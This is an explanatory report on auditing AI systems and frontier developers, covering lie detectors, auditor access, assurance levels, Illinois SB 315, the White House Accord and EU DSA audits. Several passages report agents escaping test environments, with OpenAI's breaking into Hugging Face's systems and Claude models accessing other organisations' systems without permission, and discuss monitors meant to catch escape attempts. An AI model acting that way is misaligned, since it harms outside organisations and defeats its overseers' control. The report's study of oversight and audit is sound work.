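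The third simulation tested detectors for lies told by four language models. With 3,000 conversations but no internal layers, the average score was 0.90. With only 100 conversations and one internal layer, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer it reached 0.98. Further layers added little. But when Goyal and colleagues tried the detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. For one kind of lie, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing.

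The study supports Casper and colleagues' argument for audits where the auditor suspects deception, but not for every audit. Its first two simulations used small artificial models, and the auditing programs learned from examples with known correct answers. A real auditor would rarely have such examples, so the exact scores matter less than the differences between tasks.

### Access to staff

Access to a model does not reveal how a company supervises it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

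The outside investigators of the incident had little access. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". That same month *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot.

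The pilot is more limited than promised. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, so their work is mainly indirect verification.

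In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessments' narrow scopes. Von Arx said that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restrictions matter because employees who volunteer information can reveal problems that interviewers didn't know to ask about.

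### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader needs to know how much an auditor took on trust. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link the auditor's access to the conclusions it can support:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs and word probabilities from several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
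| AAL-2: moderate | Months; some internals, samples of training logs and data, safety documents, incident records, and interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; full internals of all models, training data, internal communications about safety, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
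| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Nobody is using an evasion method unknown to experts or an undiscovered weakness in well-studied encryption | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It would probably miss an ability that takes great skill to elicit, or a policy that staff ignore. At AAL-2, the auditor also checks that the tested model is the one in use, and can catch careless work or a company that reports only its best test results. A company that hid a second system could still deceive the auditor.

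AAL-3 is meant to detect most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-resourced company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4, the highest level, to the verification of arms control treaties. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought that heavy investment by companies and others might make AAL-3 achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

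Auditors at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, have to track a company's computing power closely enough to notice a hidden training run, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically hard. AAL-3 also requires continuous monitoring of models in use, and someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 adds logging software with mathematically proven security, and tests that destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. It would probably also need governments to take part.

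Companies would also have to give auditors much more access. AAL-3 requires continuous access to internal communications about safety and security, which OpenAI's pilot apparently does not offer, so early 2027 looks optimistic. The levels also rank confidence but do not quantify it, so AAL-2 does not correspond to a particular detection risk.

### Protecting confidential information

Companies have reasons to limit access, because an auditor could leak trade secrets, personal data or the model. But confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had cited trade secrets in seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

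Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** the model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor sends tests to run on its internals. The auditor can first develop the tests on a mock model. Some results could still help someone reconstruct the real one, so developers need a way to dispute particular requests.
- **Physical:** the auditor works in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.
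- **Legal:** contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues argue that together these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to the level companies already accept with employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The auditor needs secrecy too, because a company that sees the tests can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also hide the tests from the company. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

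A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a framework that builds such proofs into the development and operation of AI systems. For the hiring tool, it could work like this:

1. The software company publishes a commitment to version 4.2, a kind of digital seal that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
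2. It converts the scoring calculation into a series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit.
3. For each application, it supplies the score and a proof that the sealed model produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

The company proves that it knows secret model parameters *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the circuit, *x* the application and *y* the score.

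Such a proof would prevent the trick in Goyal and colleagues' second simulation, because the company could not pass off one application's score as another's. But it would not show that the applications were representative, that the score was fair or that the employer used the sealed version. Scaramuzza and colleagues present the proofs as evidence for an auditor to assess, not as a compliance decision.

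The proofs also take a lot of computing. Neural networks use some operations that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, so the company has to add lookup tables to the circuit. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, a fairly small image-recognition model, so it is unclear how well it would work for the largest language models.

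They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make sense for audits on demand, when an auditor asks for evidence on particular results. For a constant stream of results, a company can prove a random sample with less computation, but the auditor then gets only a statistical guarantee. Another option is secure hardware that attests which program it ran, though the auditor has to trust the hardware.

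For the hiring tool, an auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement and worked at the software company's offices could learn more than from a proof, and for less money. A proof would be more useful to the German employer, who could check, without seeing the model, that a disputed ranking came from the audited version.

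## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

An auditor of the hiring tool can take requirements from New York's law, the AI Act or a contract. For frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the most specific commitments are often in safety policies they wrote themselves. Such a policy typically describes which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, which results would make it act, and which safeguards it would then add. The developer can usually rewrite the policy, so an auditor who takes criteria from it is using a standard the developer controls.

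### Three questions about a safety policy

Suppose a developer's policy promises to test every new model on 20 simulated cyberattacks and to restrict any model that completes more than 10. The next model completes 9, and the company releases it without restrictions. An auditor could be asked to answer any of these questions:

| Question | Source of criteria | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
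| Did the company follow its policy? | The policy, once the auditor has made it precise | Yes, if the auditor confirms the result and the released model is the one the company tested |
| Does the company satisfy the law? | A statute such as the one in Illinois | Probably yes, because the statute requires a threshold but does not set one |
| Is the policy adequate? | No agreed source | Only parts of the answer |

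The company could have set the limit at 15 attacks and received the same answers to the first two questions. Whether a limit of 10 is low enough depends on how much damage a model that completes 9 attacks could do, and on how much risk the public should have to accept.

An auditor can still gather evidence on whether the policy is adequate. If the model completes 14 attacks when it gets more time or better tools, the company's test underestimates what it can do. The auditor can also compare the limit with those of other developers, or point out a risk that the policy omits. But deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgement, like choosing the minimum recall under Article 15. An auditor who reports only that the company followed its policy should therefore state that they give no opinion on whether the policy is good enough.

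### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act goes further than earlier laws in California and New York because it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

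The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The maker of the hiring tool would be far below both limits. If it built the tool on a large language model, the Act could cover that model's developer.

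The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From that day, large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. The duties to publish a safety policy and to hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

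The Act calls the safety policy a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and risks from using models inside the company. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. A developer that breaks its own policy therefore also breaks the law, and an auditor can often use the same evidence to check compliance with both.

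The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but only the word "material" indicates how likely it must be.

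### The rules for the Illinois audit

The Act is fairly detailed about the audit itself, though several of its terms leave the developer or the auditor some discretion:

| Subject | Rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The auditor follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards, since frontier AI has no agreed set |
| Competence | The auditor has experience of working with experts in frontier model safety | How much experience is enough |
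| Independence | Neither party has a financial interest in the other, and the fee does not depend on the results | What counts as a financial interest; the developer still chooses and pays the auditor |
| Access | The auditor sees all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Who decides what is necessary |
| Conclusion | The report describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations | How many failures are compatible with substantial compliance |
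| Retention | The developer keeps the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years | Which model counts if the company has several |
| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | How much it can justifiably redact |

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, and disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest. This is a clear improvement on current practice. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports on frontier AI rarely disclose how companies choose and pay evaluators.

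The rule on access is the weakest of these. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict the auditor's ability to copy material, keep it or even take notes. An auditor who cannot keep evidence may be unable to show later what a finding was based on. One solution is for both sides to agree that the developer will preserve a sealed copy of everything the auditor relied on.

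Like the public, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive only a redacted copy of the report from the developer. If they request access, the Act entitles them only to the report "with redactions". The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version, so investigators may be able to obtain the missing passages later.

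The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate. The auditor may recommend better policies and processes, but only for complying with the Act. On a literal reading, a developer could describe a weak approach to each of the ten matters, follow it and pass. Having to describe how it incorporates national and international standards might discourage a developer from doing this, but it only has to explain its approach to those standards.

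A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Because $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue, bad publicity may matter more. The penalty also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, since "we will test models as appropriate" is harder to break than "we will test every model for 30 days before release."

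If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The auditor therefore needs every version from the audit period. If the company in the earlier example raised its limit from 10 attacks to 15 in March, releasing a model in February that had completed 12 would still have broken the policy, but an auditor who used only the current version would miss the violation.

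The first reports may take some time. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor who began in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

### Other laws and the federal threat

The Illinois law uses the same basic template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, but Latham & Watkins find no equivalent of Illinois's audit duty in the other two. Under that duty, someone other than the developer checks what the developer reports about itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

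Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, report to the European Commission on their models, and periodically assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

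The code therefore covers adequacy, which the Illinois audit leaves out, but the company makes the assessment itself. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions, such as when the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Testing a model is narrower than auditing a company's compliance with its whole framework.

Congress could override the state laws. A White House policy framework proposes to pre-empt state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry based on a copy from 1 July. The proposal was not law as of that date. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework to the same week of June as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

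The Illinois audit requirement was still law in late October, when the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* described it alongside new California and Virginia measures on registering or licensing auditors. No audit is due before 2028, so Congress has more than a year to change the rules before anyone has tried them.

The Illinois law also lets developers comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must require incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

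### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

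Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also have to stop models from breaking into other systems.
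2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It resembles the Illinois law in requiring outside scrutiny but leaves almost every detail open:

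| | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law | Voluntary commitment |
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended" |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| Independence | No financial interest; fee independent of results | "Independent", without a definition |
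| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Not specified |
| Who receives the results | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the board |
| Penalty | Up to $3 million per violation | None |

The phrase "as intended" limits the third layer in particular. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so the outsider checks whether they operate that way but need not judge their design. The maker of the hiring tool could have passed such a check with a bias procedure that allowed a ratio of 0.65, because the procedure worked as intended. The choice between an auditor and an evaluator also matters, because an evaluator might measure a model's abilities without reaching a verdict on the controls.

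Several of the practices already existed at the six companies but had not prevented serious failures. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which bypassed an OpenAI mechanism meant to keep it off the web. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

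That report suggests a test of the second layer. The Accord requires companies to "empower" the internal team, so an auditor could collect every warning the team sent to executives over a year and trace what happened to each one. If executives dismissed most of the serious warnings without giving a reason, the team had little power in practice.

The signatories and the White House assessed the Accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text supports Amodei's description better, because it mentions that laws or regulations may make sense later and describes the third layer in so little detail that two auditors could do very different work under it.

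### One promise, four criteria

The first layer includes a promise about behaviour, and developing criteria for it works the same way as for a promise in a single company's policy. Here it is as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), with the words that leave the company discretion in bold:

> **ensure** that their models do not hack or access **technical systems** in **unintended** ways

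"Ensure" could mean preventing every break-in or having good controls against them. "Technical systems" could include the company's own servers or be limited to those of outsiders. "Unintended" is the most flexible term, because a company could decide after an incident that it had meant to allow the access, or give every model permission to use the whole internet.

The auditor can narrow all three before collecting evidence. Suppose the auditor and the company agree that the promise covers every system outside the model's assigned workspace, including the company's own, and that any access missing from a list written before the run is unintended. Separate criteria then cover the outcome and the controls:

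| Criterion | Evidence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before every run, staff list the systems the model may access, and why it needs each one | Dated records of runs | Draw 59 runs at random and check the lists and their dates |
| No model accesses a system that is not on its list | Network logs that the models cannot alter, and complaints from outsiders | Compare the logs with the lists, then follow up every complaint |
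| Monitoring catches at least 90% of attempts to leave the workspace | Attempts planted by the auditor | Make 76 attempts without warning the monitoring team, and accept at most three misses |
| Staff fix the cause of any break-in before they repeat the run | Incident files and changes to the software | Trace each incident from the first alert to the repair, then test the repair |

The sample sizes follow from the method used for the hidden instructions in CVs. If 5% of runs had no proper list, a random sample of 59 runs would have a less than 5% chance of including none of them. Likewise, a monitor that caught only 90% of attempts would have a less than 5% chance of missing three or fewer out of 76.

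A smaller test could give a misleading pass. If the auditor planted 60 attempts and the monitor caught 57, the measured catch rate would be 95%, well above the threshold. But a monitor with a true catch rate of 90% would do at least that well about 14% of the time. Planted attempts also have to resemble what a capable model would try, which is harder than planting a wrong score in a list of job applicants.

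Suppose the company meets the criteria on lists, monitoring and repairs, but one model got into a university's server for ten minutes before staff stopped it. Ames reads "ensure" as a promise about outcomes and reports that the company broke it, while Brandt reads it as a promise about controls and reports that the company kept it. With separate findings, a reader can at least see that Ames and Brandt agree on the facts.

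Before the Accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents too, as Mascellino reports. Under Ames's reading, one more such case would break the promise. Under Brandt's, it would not if the controls were good enough, but someone would have to define what counts as good enough.

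A company can follow its policy even if the policy is inadequate, as the 90% threshold shows. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month and its models try to leave the workspace in one task out of 10,000. The monitor could then miss 10 of the 100 attempts each month and still meet the criterion. At a company that runs 1,000 tasks a month with the same rate of attempts, the monitor would miss about one attempt every eight years. The auditor can include this calculation in the report, but the policy alone does not determine how many missed attempts are acceptable.

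### Whether outside assessments so far amount to audits

Outsiders have so far examined only parts of frontier developers' work, as in the short investigation of the Hugging Face incident and the projects by Apollo Research and Transluce in OpenAI's pilot. All three could supply evidence for an audit. Apollo's work, for example, bears directly on whether monitoring would catch a model that tries to escape. But none is broad enough to show whether OpenAI followed its whole safety policy, so under the stricter definitions of Brundage and colleagues, they are better described as assessments than as audits.

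Developers mostly support outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in July that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees that third parties should test" AI systems, and that the tests should help to develop standards. Clark was praising a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also welcomed. They agree on testing, which is easier to accept than giving an outsider the authority to report that a company broke its own rules. Their agreement also implies that the standards have yet to be developed, as OpenAI acknowledged when critics called its pilot too narrow.

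The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and contributed to the Illinois bill, wants auditors to work like financial accounting firms. It argues that a firm risks its reputation with every signature, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. That risk gives an auditor good reason to be careful, but Andersen's collapse came too late for the investors who had relied on those accounts. Others could also judge Andersen's work against detailed accounting rules, whereas an auditor of a frontier developer could approve a weak policy without breaking any comparable rule.

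CDT is more cautious about what assessors can deliver. It expects outside assessments to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but notes that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. This disagreement mainly affects judgements about adequacy, since an auditor does not need a theory of catastrophic risk to check whether a company ran the tests it had promised.

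### Who could judge adequacy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go well beyond the Accord. The legislation would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

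An auditor could use dated records to check the waiting period, once the law defined "much stronger". But to block risky training, the government would have to decide how much risk is too much. A public authority, rather than the company, would then judge what is adequate, and auditors could derive criteria from its decisions.

For this to work, the authority would have to publish its reasoning. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the federal government already offers developers a voluntary review of frontier models, but under a framework it has not made public. There may be security reasons to keep some tests secret. But if the thresholds are secret too, an independent auditor cannot use them, and the public cannot tell whether a model that passed met a strict or a lenient standard.

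## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

After testing, the auditor has one finding for each criterion and must combine them into a single verdict. Suppose the hiring tool meets 13 of the 14 criteria in the audit for the New York law. Whether it passes depends on how much the one failure matters and on the rule the auditor uses to combine findings. The auditor should settle both before seeing any results.

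### How large a fault must be to matter

A fault is *material* if it could change what a reader decides. Suppose the employer reports an impact ratio of 0.87 for women. If the auditor recalculates it as 0.86, no reader would act differently, but if the auditor gets 0.67, the error is material because the true figure is below four-fifths and the reported one is not.

Financial auditors often set materiality by starting from a percentage of profit, such as 5%, but AI auditors have no such convention and must choose a threshold for each criterion. A percentage can also hide who is affected. Suppose the New York employer reforms its process, and the next year 15 of 1,500 rejections are sent without anyone opening the application. That is 1%, which is immaterial if the auditor tolerates 2%. But if all 15 applicants were over 60, readers of the audit report would want to know.

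Certification auditors grade faults. A *major nonconformity* casts doubt on whether the system can do what it is meant to do, and the company has to fix it before getting a certificate. A *minor nonconformity* is a limited lapse that the company can correct later. Several minor ones involving the same requirement can add up to a major one.

Accountants grade their opinions instead. An auditor gives a *qualified* opinion if the accounts are sound except for one material fault, and an *adverse* opinion if the accounts have faults throughout. An auditor who lacks the evidence to judge gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, which is neither a pass nor a fail.

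### Reasonable and limited assurance

Verdicts also differ in how much assurance they give. With reasonable assurance, the auditor makes a positive statement, such as "the impact ratios are correct in all material respects". Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the ratios are wrong.

For reasonable assurance on the hiring tool, the auditor might recompute every ratio from the raw data. For limited assurance, the auditor might compare the ratios with last year's and ask about any differences. The limited review could miss a mistake that the employer made in both years. A hurried reader may not notice the difference between the two assurance statements, so the report should explain it.

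### Three rules for combining findings

The auditor could require the tool to meet every criterion, fail it only for serious faults, or give it a score and pass it at 90% or more. Meeting 13 of 14 criteria is a score of 93%. The verdict then depends on which criterion the tool failed:

| Rule | Nobody wrote down the duties of the person accountable for bias | The employer reported a ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.67 |
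|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | Fail | Fail |
| Serious faults only | Pass, with a deadline for correction | Fail |
| Score of at least 90% | Pass | Pass |

The score is the worst of the three because it counts a false ratio the same as a missing job description. Weighting the criteria would help, but someone has to choose the weights. The rule on serious faults avoids this problem only if the auditor decides which faults are serious before the test. Otherwise, the auditee can argue afterward that its failure is minor.

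Requiring every criterion leaves the least room for argument, but it magnifies the auditor's mistakes. Suppose each criterion wrongly fails a compliant tool 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. A tool that really meets all 14 criteria then passes with a probability of only:

0.95^14 ≈ 0.49

To compare the rules, suppose also that the auditor catches a real fault 90% of the time and classes four of the 14 criteria as serious:

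| Rule | A compliant tool passes | A tool with one real, serious fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 49% | 5% |
| Every criterion, with an independent second test of each failure | 97% | 18% |
| Serious faults only | 81% | 9% |
| Score of at least 90% | 85% | 55% |

A second test lets most compliant tools pass, but it also gives the audit a second chance to miss a real fault. The errors may also not be independent. If several criteria rely on one faulty log, they will tend to fail together. If we don't assume independence, a compliant tool's chance of passing all 14 criteria could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. An auditor using the strictest rule should therefore find out why a criterion failed before announcing the verdict.

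### The audits under the Digital Services Act

The fullest public record of audit verdicts comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. Their duties include handling reports of illegal content, protecting minors, explaining their recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see), and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

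The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the audit rules. For each duty, the auditor must estimate the audit risk and set criteria and a materiality threshold before testing. The auditor then examines the platform's internal controls and tests the service, including its algorithms, wherever there is reasonable doubt. The auditor must justify the samples in the report. The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test environments, and may not interfere.

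The auditor needs reasonable assurance for each conclusion, which can be one of three:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it set itself, or suggests improvements that would not change the result.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion has to explain why.

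### What the reports found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years. KPMG itself audits some of the platforms.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
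| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 most services failed overall, although only 6% of conclusions on individual duties were negative. The strict rule largely explains this. If a platform had 50 duties and each independently had a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would have no negative conclusions only about 5% of the time. The separate conclusions are therefore more useful than the overall result for comparing platforms.

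Even the number of negative reports in the first year is uncertain. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of 19 as negative, apparently because it includes reports in which the auditor gave no overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) counts two overall disclaimers in one place but names three services in another.

The fall in negative conclusions is weak evidence that platforms improved. Four services were new in 2025, X (formerly Twitter) had changed auditors, and the percentages leave out duties on which auditors declined to reach a conclusion. Some results also got worse. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about the content they reported and how to challenge the decision.

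The auditors differed most visibly on systemic risks. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Their first-year conclusions on these duties compare as follows with those of FTI Consulting:

| Auditor | Examples of services | Conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks |
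|---|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube | None for Facebook and Instagram; no negative ones for YouTube |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress | None on the main duties |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com | No negative ones |
| FTI Consulting | X | Negative on two main duties |

### When auditors declined to conclude

KPMG found that 9 of the 19 services had several disclaimers of opinion in the first year. In the second year, auditors declined to conclude on the duty to identify systemic risks for 18% of services, and on the safety of minors for 14%. Facebook, Instagram and the online shop Zalando had the highest shares of duties without a conclusion, between 17% and 20%. Zalando's auditors cited insufficient evidence, while the main reason for Facebook and Instagram was that the Commission was already investigating them.

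*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY skipped in its audit of Facebook. EY said it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission's investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. It also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The European Contact Group, an industry group, had advised auditors not to reach a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

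Holznagel finds no legal basis for skipping these duties. The explanation is also weak because some unseen document could contradict any audit. Under the delegated regulation, outside warnings such as official reports are grounds for doubt, and an auditor who has doubts must do more tests. An auditor who still cannot reach a conclusion could at least publish the results of those tests.

FTI showed that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might decide differently, and then hired another firm, BDO, which drew no conclusions on the duties under investigation. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules require periodic changes of auditor.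 But a platform that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has some control over the verdict it receives.

The missing conclusions also led to inconsistent overall opinions. In 2025 BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the many investigations, even though X had no negative conclusion on any single duty. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. The delegated regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion, so BDO's opinion on X does not follow from the rules. The regulation does not specify which opinion an auditor should give when conclusions are missing.

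In the first year, auditors also disagreed on how to treat duties that nobody could test yet. For example, the DSA lets users take disputes to outside settlement bodies, but the Commission had not published its list of them. Zalando's auditor issued a disclaimer on this duty. According to KPMG, other auditors left such duties out of the audit, or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could.

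### Criteria written by the platform

More broadly, Holznagel criticizes auditors for letting platforms interpret the law. In its reports on Facebook, EY used the text of the DSA as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms where they existed. EY's agreement with Meta, which owns Facebook, barred EY from interpreting the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block.

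The delegated regulation partly supports the auditors, because it requires them to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel replies, more convincingly, that they still have to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. An auditor can start from the figure of seven, but has to reject it if the law requires earlier action. Otherwise the platform could pass by meeting its own standard, like the company whose bias procedure allowed a ratio of 0.65. FTI again did more. For example, it used readability tests to check whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language.

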